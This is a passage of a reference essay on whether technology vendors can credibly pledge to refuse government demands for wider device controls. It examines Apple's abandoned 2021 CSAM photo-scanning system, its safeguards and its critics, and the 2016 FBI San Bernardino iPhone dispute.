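# Can Technology Vendors Credibly Promise to Refuse Government Demands for Wider Device Controls?

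## What makes a vendor's promise to refuse believable

In August 2021 Apple announced software that would compare the photos users upload from their iPhones to iCloud with a list of digital fingerprints, or hashes, of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Apple promised in its *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) to refuse any government demand to add non-CSAM images to the list. In August 2025 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, said in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips have no backdoors (hidden ways in) or kill switches (functions that let someone other than the owner disable a device remotely). It also ruled out adding them, because they would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

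Both statements are refusal pledges, public promises by a vendor to turn down government demands to widen a control in its product. Apple had designed a control and promised to keep it narrow, while Nvidia promised that there was no control to widen. Either way, the customer has to decide whether to believe the vendor before any government has tested the promise.

### Controls, updates and expansion

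A device-level control is a function in a device's hardware, firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware) or system software that checks, reports on or limits what the owner does. Apple's photo check would have been one, as would a chip function that reported the chip's location or stopped the chip from starting up outside approved countries.

Vendors can change such a control long after the sale through signed updates. The vendor uses a secret key to sign new firmware or a new set of rules, producing a signature that is valid only for that file. Every device carries a matching public key, checks the signature before installing anything, and rejects files that an outsider has written or altered. Device security depends on signed updates because they deliver fixes for newly discovered flaws, but whoever holds the secret key also decides what the device will do in the future. A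 vendor can divide that power among several key holders, an arrangement called threshold signing. Apple planned to include its hash list in the operating system of every iPhone and iPad, so an operating system update could have changed the list.

Expansion here means a change that makes an existing control cover more content, people, places or purposes, or that makes an optional control compulsory. Adding political images to a CSAM list would be an expansion of content. Using a location check meant to catch smuggled chips to enforce an unrelated sanction would be an expansion of purpose. The definition includes optional controls because Nvidia argues in its post that phone features such as remote wiping are no model for a kill switch, since the user controls them. That is a fair description of those features today, but a government could order the vendor to remove the user's choice, and for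 a software feature that may require only an update.

Surveillance researchers have an older name for much of this, function creep. *The Concept of Function Creep* (Koops, 2021) begins with the common understanding of the term as the expansion of a system "beyond its original purposes", but finally adopts a narrower definition, an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Both parts of that definition weaken a vendor's pledge, because outsiders cannot punish a change they do not perceive, and when they do perceive one, the vendor can dispute that it broke the pledge.

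### Where the pressure comes from, and what vendors do about it

Governments can press a vendor with a legal order, with a new law, or through their control over access to a market.

A legal order uses existing powers, such as warrants and subpoenas. In *The New Writs of Assistance*, Samuel (2018) doubts that American companies can reliably defeat such orders in court. Congress has given the government wide authority to demand information and help. Where no specific statute applies, judges have interpreted the All Writs Act, a general law on court orders, as authorising a good deal of open-ended assistance.

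New legislation changes what a government may demand. In 2025, TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* reported that a US lawmaker had proposed making location verification and start-up restrictions compulsory on AI chips to stop smuggling to China. Such a rule also applies to competitors, so a vendor that obeys it has less reason to fear losing customers to them.

A government that controls access to a market can pressure a company without issuing a formal order. *Digital Switzerlands* (Eichensehr, 2019), a study of how technology companies deal with states, lists threats to ban products, tie a company up in expensive litigation, break it up under competition law, or move against its local assets and staff. Nvidia came under pressure from Beijing to show that its chips had no such controls, while some in Washington wanted them built. According to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after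 China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025), the company posted its defense after a Chinese regulator summoned it over alleged security risks in its AI chips.

A vendor can comply with a demand, challenge it in court, withdraw the feature, leave the market or bargain. Vendors usually comply with routine requests. *Developments in the Law* (2018), a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports that in one six-month period Google received 16,823 requests and Twitter 2,111, and each produced at least some information for about 80 percent of them. Those requests were for data the companies already held, so the figure is weak evidence of how vendors respond to demands to redesign a product.

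Litigation gives a vendor time and usually publicity. A Lawfare summary of legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's work on these companies lists it alongside minimal compliance and a quieter method of resistance, designing products to make surveillance harder from the outset. A vendor that withdraws the feature the government wants to change may keep its promise to the letter, but its customers lose the feature's benefits. A vendor that leaves the market gives up all its revenue there. Bargaining falls between these options and can produce a delay, a narrower version of the demand, or a concession on some other matter. It is also the easiest way to weaken a pledge without openly breaking it, because the vendor and the government can agree to interpret the promise so that the concession does not count as a breach.

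### Promises that bind

Economists call a promise credible if, when the time comes, the party that made it will still find it worth keeping or will be unable to break it. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) illustrates this with the sale of a house. The buyer values the house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000, but the seller knows the buyer would pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. At $16,001, the buyer would gain $3,999 from the purchase but lose $5,000 on the bet. The buyer now has reason to refuse any price above $16,000, so the seller must accept that amount or lose the sale.

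The bet makes a concession costly, but other arrangements can make it impossible. Schelling mentions the time lock on a bank vault, which protects the clerk as well as the money because threatening someone who cannot open the door is pointless. A vendor that has never built a control, and could not build one quickly, has some of the same protection.

Most vendors back their promises with their reputation rather than a bet or a time lock. Schelling treats reputation as a potent means of commitment, and sometimes the only one. But it works only if the audience learns both what was promised and what happened in the end. The main weakness of refusal pledges is that many surveillance orders forbid the recipient from disclosing the order, so the audience may never learn whether the vendor refused.

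Schelling also pointed out that the seller can pay the third party to release the buyer from the bet. Such contracts move the negotiation to someone else, in the hope that they will be harder to reach or less willing to give way. A vendor gains little from a contract made under the law of the country making the demand if that country's legislature can cancel it.

In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) study a similar problem in the history of the English Crown. A ruler can make promises credible by setting a precedent of responsible behaviour, or by accepting constraints that prevent breaking them. They found that the first had very rarely lasted. Early Stuart kings extracted "forced loans" under threat and repaid them late. Of £111,891 borrowed nominally for one year in 1604–05, £20,363 was still outstanding in December 1609. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the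 Crown needed the consent of Parliament, which represented the owners of wealth, to change its agreements. Government borrowing grew more than tenfold in nine years.

Their explanation for why reputation fails also applies to companies. A good reputation is worth protecting because it brings future business, but a ruler who may not survive a war cares much less about the future, and so breaks promises when the strain is greatest. Institutions supplement reputation by continuing to constrain the ruler at those moments. The analogy is limited because Parliament constrained the same Crown that had made the promises, whereas a vendor makes its promise and is then asked to break it by a government that writes the laws. A constraint on the vendor is therefore most useful when the government making the demand cannot lift it.

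American consumer law can give a vendor a legal reason to keep its promise, but this may not extend to demands from the US government itself. In August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, including Apple, that a firm may be deceiving its customers unlawfully if it promises secure communications and then weakens them to satisfy a foreign government. A firm that breaks such a promise therefore risks a legal penalty as well as lost sales. The warning concerned foreign demands. Eichensehr thinks a government is unlikely to write rules requiring companies to resist its own requests, and expects rules on the subject to favour the government's interests.

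### A rough test

A simple inequality puts these considerations side by side. It is this reference's own illustration, and the figures are invented. A vendor refuses a demand when

d × L + K > F

Here d is the chance that a breach becomes known, L is the vendor's loss if it does, K is the cost of building the change, and F is the cost of refusing. The left side is the vendor's expected cost of complying.

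Suppose that exposure would cost the vendor $8bn in lost sales and penalties (L), that the chance of exposure is one in four (d = 0.25), and that the engineering would cost $0.1bn (K). The expected cost of complying is then 0.25 × $8bn + $0.1bn, or $2.1bn. The vendor would rather pay a $1bn fine than comply, but it would comply rather than lose a market worth $20bn. More transparency would not make the promise believable in the second case, because even certain exposure would raise the expected cost of complying to only $8.1bn.

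Secrecy changes the result when penalties are smaller. If a gag order cuts d to 0.02, the expected loss from exposure falls to $0.16bn, and the modest engineering cost can determine whether the vendor refuses.

| Situation | d × L | K | Sum | F | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, breach may well come out | $2bn | $0.1bn | $2.1bn | $1bn | refuses |
| Loss of a large market | $2bn | $0.1bn | $2.1bn | $20bn | gives way |
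| Secret order, control not yet built | $0.16bn | $0.1bn | $0.26bn | $0.2bn | refuses |
| Secret order, control already built | $0.16bn | about zero | $0.16bn | $0.2bn | gives way |

The last row reflects what happens to K once a control exists. A British case gives an idea of the scale, although it involved a network filter and the demand came from film studios, not a government. The internet provider BT used a system called Cleanfeed to block child abuse sites. In 2011 the High Court ordered BT to block Newzbin2, a site that indexed pirated films, which meant adapting Cleanfeed. BT estimated that complying would cost about £5,000 at the start and £100 for each later notice of a new address (MarkJ, 2011, *Court Gives UK ISP BT 14 Days to Block the Newzbin2 Piracy Website*).

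The low figure also counted against BT in court. The judge had already concluded that the cost to the company would be "modest and proportionate". When he later ordered BT to pay for the blocking, he found that its estimate supported that conclusion. BT's other defences included a European ban on making providers monitor traffic generally, but the court held that the order required no such monitoring, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. An existing control can therefore weaken a vendor's position by reducing both the cost of complying and the strength of its legal case. Samuel similarly concludes that, because companies can't be relied on to resist demands for personal data after the fact, the law should limit beforehand what they can learn about people and how long they keep it.

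All four quantities change. Dutta (2024), in a formal model that builds on Schelling, finds that a bargainer's power to commit depends on what it demands, so the strength of a commitment is not a fixed trait of the party that makes it. Eichensehr notes that users might side with the government after a major terrorist attack, which would lower L just when F is rising and officials are likely to press hardest.

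The inequality also omits executives' beliefs. A chief executive may refuse at a loss out of conviction, or comply out of a sincere belief that the government is right. One concession may also bring demands from other governments, which the inequality ignores unless their effect is added to L. And F covers only money, while states can also arrest employees. Brazilian police arrested Facebook's vice-president for Latin America in March 2016 because WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, had allegedly failed to hand over users' messages under a court order. He was released a day later. WhatsApp maintained that it did not store the messages, so the inability that protects Schelling's bank clerk did not protect this executive from arrest.

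### Questions for each case

Assessing any case of a vendor under pressure starts with exactly what the vendor promised. A pledge never to add a category of image leaves less room for reinterpretation than a general commitment to privacy. The assessment also depends on who could demand what and under which power, what fines, lost sales or danger to staff would have followed a refusal, and whether the capability already existed or the vendor would have had to build it.

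Whether a vendor's promise is believable also depends on whether outsiders would learn that it had been broken. Companies publish transparency reports that count government requests, and Eichensehr credits competitors and campaign groups with turning this voluntary practice into an industry standard. Amazon was late to adopt it, issuing its first report in June 2015. But a count of data requests may not reveal that a vendor has changed the device itself. Outsiders would learn of such a change only if they could inspect the update or if someone inside the company disclosed it.

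## Apple's 2021 promise about its photo-scanning hash list

Apple announced its photo-scanning system in early August 2021 and planned to release it in the United States later that year. Within days, it pledged to refuse government demands to expand the system and published a detailed design that was supposed to let outsiders check that pledge. Comparing the pledge with the design shows how much of the protection came from engineering and how much depended on trusting Apple.

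### How the check would have worked

A cryptographic hash changes completely when one pixel changes, so it cannot find an edited copy of a picture. Apple therefore used a perceptual hash, NeuralHash, which gives visually similar images the same number. According to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), a technical summary of the plan, a photo would keep its number after slight cropping or conversion to black and white. NeuralHash could find copies of pictures already on a list, but it could not identify what a new picture showed.

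The list would come from child-safety organisations, including the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for CSAM reports. Apple would encrypt ("blind") the hashes so that nobody could read them on a phone, and build them into the operating system.

When a user uploaded a photo to iCloud, the phone would compute the photo's NeuralHash and compare it with the blinded list using private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding the entries two lists share without exposing the rest. The result would be encrypted so that neither the phone nor its owner could read it. The phone would put this result in a "safety voucher" with a low-resolution copy of the photo and send the voucher to Apple with the upload.

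Apple could learn nothing from a single match. The system split the key to the vouchers into shares, and Apple's servers could rebuild it only after an account's matches reached a threshold. In Apple's example, anyone with ten of a secret's 1,000 shares can rebuild it, but nine shares reveal nothing about it. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) treats this as a new variant of private set intersection that reveals the overlap between two lists only when the overlap is large enough. Phones would also send some dummy vouchers so Apple could not count an account's matches below the threshold.

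Apple expected to set the initial threshold for flagging an account at 30 matching images. In its *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*, Apple (2021) reported comparing 100 million photos that were not CSAM with NCMEC's hashes and finding three false matches. A test on about 500,000 pornographic images of adults produced no false matches. To be safe, Apple assumed a much higher error rate of one in a million, and chose 30 to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion.

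Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's servers could open the matching vouchers and no others. A different perceptual hash would check the low-resolution copies, and then Apple's staff would look at them. If they saw CSAM, they would disable the account and report it to NCMEC, which works with the police.

### The wording of the promise

Apple published an FAQ on 9 August that addressed whether governments could force it to add other images to the list: "Apple will refuse any such demands." Daring Fireball's *Apple Publishes FAQ for Their New Child Safety Features* reproduces the full answer, in which Apple said it had "steadfastly refused" earlier demands to weaken users' privacy, an allusion to its dispute with the FBI over a locked iPhone. Apple also said it would refuse any government's request to expand the technology beyond CSAM stored in iCloud.

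MacRumors' *Apple Publishes FAQ to Address Concerns About CSAM Detection and Messages Scanning* pointed out that Apple began most of its yes-or-no answers with a plain "No", but not its answer about government demands to expand the hash list. Apple revised the FAQ later that month. The new answer began with "No" and said Apple "would refuse such demands". It also described the system's design as an obstacle to them, whereas the first version had relied mainly on refusal and human review.

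Apple's answer was fairly broad if read as a promise. It ruled out checking for new kinds of image, as well as extending the check to photos outside iCloud at a government's request. In the threat model review, Apple also promised to refuse any request to make its reviewers report anything other than CSAM.

But Apple did not explain how it would refuse if a country passed a law requiring it to add images and the courts upheld that law. It could pay the penalties, switch the check off in that country or stop selling there, but it did not commit to any of these. A commenter in the forum thread on TidBITS's *FAQ about Apple's Expanded Protections for Children* noted that American law requires companies to report CSAM they find, and suggested that China could impose the same duty for a different set of images.

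Apple also did not promise to tell anyone about a demand. If a secret order had forced it to comply, as one forced Yahoo to adapt an existing mail filter, the pledge would not have helped users find out.

The pledge also covered only requests from governments. Apple could still widen the check on its own initiative, and its technical summary said that its child-safety efforts would "evolve and expand over time". It probably meant further protection for children. Still, a company under informal pressure can present an expansion as its own decision, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise.

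The last gap in Apple's promise to add only CSAM was that Apple could not see the images behind the hashes it received, because American law does not allow it to hold such material. A government could therefore pressure a child-safety organisation instead of Apple. Apple accepted this in its threat model, where it assumed that other images might enter the list through error or coercion.

### Safeguards in the design

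Apple published the threat model review on 13 August, four days after the FAQ. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) quotes its central aim, that users should not have to trust Apple, or even several organisations colluding under the same government.

Apple said it would include only hashes supplied by at least two child-safety organisations in countries with different governments. It would discard any hash that came from only one country, even if several organisations there had supplied it.

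Apple would also ship the same signed operating system, containing the same list and matching software, to every user in the world. It would never update the list separately, so it could not give one dissident or one country a special list without giving it to everyone.

Finally, Apple would publish a root hash for each version of the list. This is a short value calculated from the whole encrypted list, and it changes if the list does. Users could compare the published value with the one in their phone's settings. An outside auditor, working on Apple's premises, could confirm without seeing any images that a list with that root hash contained only entries the organisations had in common.

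### Searching for one protest poster

A government might want to identify everyone who keeps a particular protest poster in iCloud Photos. 9to5Mac (2021) raised the similar case of the Tiananmen Square "Tank Man" photograph, which China censors.

If the government asks Apple to add the poster's hash, Apple has pledged to refuse. The government might have more success asking a child-safety organisation in its own country to add the poster to its collection. If the organisation agrees, Apple compares that collection with one from another country, finds the poster in only one of them, and discards the hash.

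Now the government persuades a second state, whose organisation lists the same poster. The poster's hash then goes into the list on every iPhone. An audit would not expose the problem, since the auditor checks only that both organisations supplied each entry. The threshold is still an obstacle, because a person who has saved the poster once produces only one match, and Apple's servers can neither open the voucher for that match nor count it.

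The two states can get past the threshold by adding more images. The TidBITS commenter argued that a government in this position would be looking for people, and would list a set of pictures known to circulate among its opponents. If it lists 30 pictures, the system exposes only people who have saved practically all of them. With 300 listed, the system can find people who have saved a tenth of them, and with 3,000, people who have saved a hundredth.

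Alternatively, the government could order Apple to lower the threshold. Because the threshold was part of the operating system, Apple would have to lower it for every user. Apple had promised to publish the threshold for each version, but not to keep it at 30. Open Privacy, a research group that examined the system's parameters, noted that Apple reserved the right to change it as long as the risk of wrongly flagging an account stayed below one in a trillion.

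By a rough calculation, Apple could have cut the threshold by more than two-thirds at a government's request and still kept to its published limit. If false matches occur independently, a threshold of 30 and an assumed error rate of one in a million imply that Apple was allowing for a library of nearly six million photos. At the error rate Apple measured, three in 100 million, a threshold of nine would meet the same limit for the same library. Apple could not have cut the threshold to one, because at the assumed error rate about one in every hundred users with 10,000 photos would have at least one false match.

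Matches that pass the threshold go to Apple's reviewers. The second hash is unlikely to stop the poster before it reaches them, because Apple intended that hash to catch innocent images altered to resemble listed ones, and the poster is a true match. The reviewers would see that the image was a poster, and under Apple's rules they would file no report and refer the matter to Apple's engineers.

Apple relied on the reviewers to catch a corrupted list, and on the technical system to limit what corrupt reviewers could do. A government that controlled only the reviewers would gain little, since the poster would never reach them, but one that also controlled enough of the list would get the names it wanted.

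| What the government has obtained | What happens | Remaining obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| One child-safety organisation | Apple discards the poster's hash | The two-country rule |
| A second state's organisation as well | The hash enters the list on every phone | The threshold |
| Hundreds of protest images on both lists | Apple can open the matches of people who saved about 30 of them | The reviewers |
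| A lower threshold as well | Fewer matches are enough, for users everywhere | The reviewers, and publicity about the change |
| The reviewers as well | Apple reports the account holders | None in the design |

Honest reviewers might not be enough either. By the time they reject a match, Apple's servers have already opened the vouchers and linked an account to the poster. If Apple kept that record, a government could demand it with an ordinary legal order for existing data, which vendors usually obey.

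### The critics' case and Apple's replies

In the poster example, Apple leaves its own software unchanged, but critics worried mainly that a government might force Apple to change it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warned that the system would tempt liberal democracies into more surveillance and attract even more pressure from states that already censor the internet. It quoted an open letter to Apple whose signatories feared that governments would use the technology to suppress protected speech. Another open letter had gathered more than 5,500 signatures within days of the announcement, MacRumors reported, and the head of WhatsApp called the plan "the wrong approach". The Open Technology Institute at New America, a think tank, said in *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* that it had joined over 90 other civil society groups in urging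 Apple to abandon the plan.

These critics mostly doubted that Apple could control what went into the list or what its software would do in later versions; few disputed the cryptography. Eric Rescorla, an internet security engineer, examined the safeguards in detail in Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*. He acknowledged the concern, which he attributed to EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), that governments would force other content onto the list. He did not think the two-country rule resolved it, because two governments could agree to list each other's images, once or through a standing arrangement such as the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

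Rescorla also saw a way around the single worldwide list. Apple could put every country's images on every phone and then sort the matches by country on its own servers. All users would have the same list and root hash, but Apple might report a user in one country for an image it ignored elsewhere, and inspecting a phone would not reveal the sorting.

Rescorla thought the root hash gave only limited assurance, because the phone itself calculates the value that its owner checks. Researchers can study the code that Apple distributes, but that does not prove that a particular phone is running it. Most of the code is also not open source, which makes it difficult to study. When Rescorla wrote, Apple had not published the details of NeuralHash, which researchers would need in order to confirm that it worked as described.

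Apple's head of software, Craig Federighi, told the *Wall Street Journal* that many people had misunderstood the plan. He said the check ran only as part of storing a photo in iCloud and did not look at messages, other apps or web browsing. Rescorla replied that this described how Apple had built the system, and that Apple could build it differently. Reviewers needed only the low-resolution copy inside the voucher, so Apple did not have to hold the original photo, and extending the check to every picture on the phone would be fairly simple. Apple might even be able to check pictures in other companies' apps, because many apps probably display images through Apple's software. In his view Apple had "already done the hard part". BT was in the same position after it built Cleanfeed.

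Apple's better argument, made in the FAQ, was that other companies scan all the photos on their servers, whereas its own system would reveal only the matching photos of people who held a collection of known CSAM. This has some merit, because a company that scans on its own servers can change its list without leaving any trace on a customer's device, while Apple would have had to send the new list to everyone. Daring Fireball was largely persuaded, and considered human review the key to the system's trustworthiness. But it questioned how the reviewers would cope if the numbers were large, given that Facebook had made 20 million reports to NCMEC in the previous year. Server scanning is still better for users in one respect, because it cannot reach photos they never upload.

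A new root hash and a new list on every phone would be evidence that something had changed, and would give journalists and researchers a reason to ask questions. In the terms of the earlier inequality, the safeguards raised d, the chance that a breach becomes known. They also protected well against an outsider who tried to add images without Apple's cooperation. Rescorla therefore goes slightly too far in concluding that making one component verifiable achieves little because anyone who buys an Apple device already trusts Apple with their data. But Apple held the signing key and could rewrite every safeguard. If a government could coerce Apple, users would have depended mostly on the company's pledge.

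### The withdrawal and the 2023 letter

In September 2021, a month after the announcement, Apple paused the release to collect comments and make improvements. In December 2022 it announced that it would not go ahead. These dates come from Heat Initiative (2026), a campaign group that wants Apple to detect and report CSAM.

The group's chief executive, Sarah Gardner, wrote to Apple's Tim Cook in August 2023 to ask the company to honour its original plan. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, replied the next day that Apple had concluded it could not carry out the plan without endangering its users' security and privacy (Apple, 2023). He wrote that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance", and asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured such a tool to look for political activity or assist religious persecution.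 He added that designing the technology for one government could lead others to require it for new kinds of data.

Apple had answered that question two years earlier with the pledge, the two-country rule and the root hash. Neuenschwander mentioned none of them. Pixel Envy's *Apple Issues Statement Ahead of Heat Initiative Launch* (2023) pointed out that he still treated repurposing on demand as a concern, although Apple had earlier said it would refuse such demands.

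The letter only partly reverses Apple's position. Much of it concerns scanning everyone's files in the cloud, while the 2021 plan began the scanning on the phone. Apple could argue that its safeguards suited that plan but would not suit server scanning. But Neuenschwander made these points to explain why Apple had dropped the plan, and his question about reconfiguration applies to a phone at least as well as to a server. He was also replying to campaigners who were about to criticise the company in public, so he had reason to make the case against scanning as strong as he could.

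The same letter contains an example of a device-level control growing without any government demand. Alongside the photo check, Apple had announced Communication Safety, which warns children about nude images in its Messages app. In 2021 the feature covered still images, and parents had to switch it on. By August 2023 Apple had turned it on by default for all child accounts, extended it to video and to services such as AirDrop and FaceTime, and offered a related warning to adults. The software analyzes images on the device and gives Apple no access to them, so few users had cause to object. Still, a pledge to refuse governments would not have prevented Apple from extending the control to more content and more people within two years of releasing it.

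### Lawsuits over the decision not to scan

Since the withdrawal, the legal pressure on Apple in American courts has come from people who want it to scan. According to The Next Web's *Apple wins dismissal of iCloud child abuse imagery lawsuit*, two survivors of child abuse, identified as Amy and Jessica, sued in December 2024 on behalf of a proposed class of 2,680 people, saying images of their abuse continued to circulate on iCloud. They first sought around $1.2bn, and later filings put the damages as high as $32.8bn. They also asked the court to order Apple to detect, block and report such images.

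The plaintiffs relied on the system that Apple had designed and then abandoned as evidence that it could have acted. In *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM*, law professor Eric Goldman writes that Apple's change of course ensured pressure from governments and plaintiffs, because the company had shown it was willing to take the more interventionist approach.

Judge Noël Wise dismissed the case on 13 July 2026, and the plaintiffs cannot refile it. She held that Section 230, the American law that protects online services from liability for what their users post, covered the claims. She also found that no federal law required Apple to search for CSAM. BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026) reported that she put the responsibility on lawmakers, despite the possible harm to privacy. The plaintiffs' lawyers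 said they were considering an appeal.

West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, also sued Apple in a county court in February 2026, in what his office described as the first case of its kind by a government agency. The complaint compared Apple's 267 reports to NCMEC in 2023 with 1.47 million from Google and more than 30.6 million from Meta. Apple tried to move the case to federal court, but it was sent back to state court in July (Dickerson, 2026, *W.Va. CSAM suit against Apple remanded back to state court*; Douglas, 2026, *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court*).

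Apple still reports far less child sexual abuse material (CSAM) than its peers. According to the campaign group Heat Initiative, Apple made fewer than 300 reports in 2025, while Google, Meta, Amazon and TikTok each made more than a million. Different counting methods could not explain a difference that large. The group also estimates that Apple earned about $150 million over five years from customers in the United States, Britain and Australia who store CSAM on iCloud.

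None of these plaintiffs wants Apple to look for protest posters. If a court or Congress ordered Apple to scan iCloud for CSAM, Apple could obey without breaking its 2021 promise, which ruled out only scanning for other kinds of image and scanning photos kept outside iCloud. Apple would then have a working control again, and its promise not to widen that control would matter for the first time. Goldman warns that compulsory scanning would create a dangerous opening for bad actors, including governments that want to control how people behave.

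### A promise that no government tested

Apple never switched on the photo check, so no government had a working list to expand, and there is no public record of any government asking for this. The case therefore provides no direct evidence of whether Apple would have kept its promise. Its responses to actual demands from the FBI and China are a better guide.

The episode gives some idea of how much a breach might have harmed Apple. Thousands of people protested over something governments might do in the future, and Apple paused the release within a month. If the public had later learned of a real expansion, the reaction would presumably have been worse. That suggests L, the vendor's loss from exposure, was high, at least in 2021 and among people who follow such matters. The episode is much weaker evidence about a secret expansion, since the protest followed Apple's own announcement.

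Withdrawing the check probably protected users better than the promise had. A government that wants to find the poster must now make Apple finish and release the system before it can ask Apple to expand the list, and Apple would find it hard to release the system quietly. The protection is still weaker than it was before 2021, because Apple has done and published much of the design work, and because courts and legislators now know that Apple can build such a system.

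Neuenschwander's letter bears most directly on whether such promises are believable. He asked how users could know that a scanning tool had kept to its original purpose. Apple had designed unusually elaborate safeguards to address that question, but he did not offer them as an answer. If Apple no longer thought that a promise backed by audits, a two-country rule and published hashes would reassure its customers, a vendor that offers only a promise will find it harder to reassure its own.

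## Apple's disputes with the FBI and later US requests

When Apple promised in 2021 to refuse demands to widen its photo check, it cited its record of refusing governments. The best-known refusal came in 2016, when it fought an order to help the FBI get into a dead attacker's iPhone. But Apple had unlocked phones for investigators dozens of times before that dispute, and in 2025 it removed apps from its store within hours of a demand from the Trump administration.

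### Unlocking phones before iOS 8

Until 2014, an iPhone could decrypt most of its files without its owner's passcode. Apple could therefore start a locked phone with special software, signed with Apple's own key, and copy those files for the police.

Apple had assisted investigators in earlier cases when a court ordered it to. *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc. to Assist* (Orenstein, 2016), a ruling by a federal magistrate judge in Brooklyn, puts the number of those cases at 70 or more, a government figure that nobody seems to have disputed. Apple insisted on a court order but routinely did not object to one, and it gave investigators the technical wording to include in it. The orders relied on the All Writs Act, a general law on court orders from 1789.

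iOS 8, which Apple released in September 2014, ended this. The new system encrypted most personal data with a key that the phone computes from the owner's passcode and a secret number built into its processor. Apple knows neither. Nobody can simply read the secret number out of the chip, so anyone guessing passcodes has to try them on the phone itself. Apple told customers that it could no longer carry out warrants for data on these phones, which put it in the position of Schelling's bank clerk, who cannot open the vault.

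But Apple still held the key for signing software, and software controlled how quickly and how often someone could guess the passcode. The FBI's 2016 demand concerned this remaining power.

### The San Bernardino order

On 2 December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI seized an iPhone 5c used by one of them, Syed Rizwan Farook. His employer owned the phone and agreed to a search. The phone ran iOS 9, and investigators feared that it would erase its data after ten wrong passcodes.

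The U.S. Department of Justice (2016) applied for an order under the All Writs Act on 16 February 2016, telling the court that Apple had the "exclusive technical means" to help. Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym granted the order the same day. Apple (2016) complained in a letter to the Brooklyn court that it had no chance to be heard before she ruled.

The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required Apple to give the FBI three things:

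- a way around the automatic erasure, whether or not Farook had switched it on
- a way to enter passcodes electronically, through the phone's port or a wireless connection, so that nobody had to type them
- no delay between guesses beyond what the hardware itself imposed

The order suggested that Apple do this with a signed software file that would run in the phone's temporary memory without changing the stored data. The file would contain the phone's unique identifier so that it would work only on that phone. Apple could load the file on its own premises and let the FBI enter passcode guesses remotely. Apple could also propose another method, and it had five business days to object that the work was unreasonably burdensome.

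Those changes would have made most passcodes easy to find. According to Apple, the hardware takes about 80 milliseconds to test one guess. A computer could try all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in about 13 minutes, and all million six-digit ones in about 22 hours. A passcode of six random lower-case letters and digits would have taken up to five and a half years to find, so the order put owners with short passcodes at far greater risk than those with long ones.

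The FBI's demand concerned a single phone and would have removed protections from it, unlike a demand to add images to a hash list. But both kinds of demand depend on Apple's power to sign software. The identifier would have kept the FBI or a thief from altering the file to work on another phone, since changing it would invalidate Apple's signature. It would not have protected against another court order, because Apple could have put in a new identifier and signed the file again in minutes.

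Apple asked the court to cancel the order. It argued that the All Writs Act does not let judges grant a power that Congress has considered and declined to give. It also argued that computer code is speech, so forcing its engineers to write and sign this code would violate the First Amendment. Conscripting a company with no part in the crime, it argued, would also deny it due process. Apple added that if the government could order this software, it could later order software that turned on a phone's microphone or tracked its owner.

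Apple supported its claim of burden with a sworn statement from Erik Neuenschwander, who seven years later wrote the letter explaining why Apple had dropped photo scanning. He estimated that the job would take six to ten people two to four weeks. Even at a generous $10,000 per person per week, the work would cost $120,000 to $400,000, which is trivial for Apple. The engineering cost, K in the earlier inequality, therefore can't explain why Apple fought. Apple was instead concerned about how customers would react and the orders that would follow.

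The court never ruled on the dispute. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government reported that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. A week later, the government said it had opened the phone, and it asked the court to withdraw the order.

### How hard the FBI had looked for another way

Two years later, the U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) examined whether the FBI had needed Apple's help. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, had raised the possibility that colleagues had kept quiet about an existing method to win a ruling against Apple.

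The inquiry found no evidence that the FBI could open the phone when its director, James Comey, told Congress in February and March 2016 that it could not. Neither his testimony nor the court filings were inaccurate when made. But the FBI had not searched thoroughly for a way to open the phone. The unit that extracts evidence from devices in criminal cases had asked colleagues and other agencies what tools they already had, but had not asked them to check with the outside companies that sell such tools.

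The head of a separate unit, which did mostly national security work, began contacting those companies only after a managers' meeting on 11 February, five days before prosecutors went to court. He knew that one of them had almost 90 percent of a method for this model and operating system. He said the company had set the project aside but finished it after he asked. It demonstrated the method to FBI leaders on 20 March.

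The head of the criminal unit was unhappy with this success. He admitted that he had asked his colleague, "Why did you do that for?", and that he was frustrated that the case against Apple could no longer go forward. The Office of the Inspector General concluded that he may not have been interested in every possible solution. The FBI disputed part of this account, saying that there had been no delay and that the company had developed the method on its own.

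EFF took the report as support for its long-held suspicion that the FBI wanted a legal precedent more than access to this phone. The report shows that one manager wanted the case to continue, but not that the FBI's leaders did, and Hess herself pressed her staff to ask every unit for a solution. Still, the claim that only Apple could help proved wrong in less than five weeks, and a judge who had relied on it would have ordered Apple to write the software unnecessarily.

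### The Brooklyn ruling

Thirteen days after the San Bernardino order, James Orenstein ruled for Apple in the Brooklyn case. The phone belonged to Jun Feng, who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to sell methamphetamine. It was an iPhone 5s running iOS 7, so Apple could still unlock it with its existing tools.

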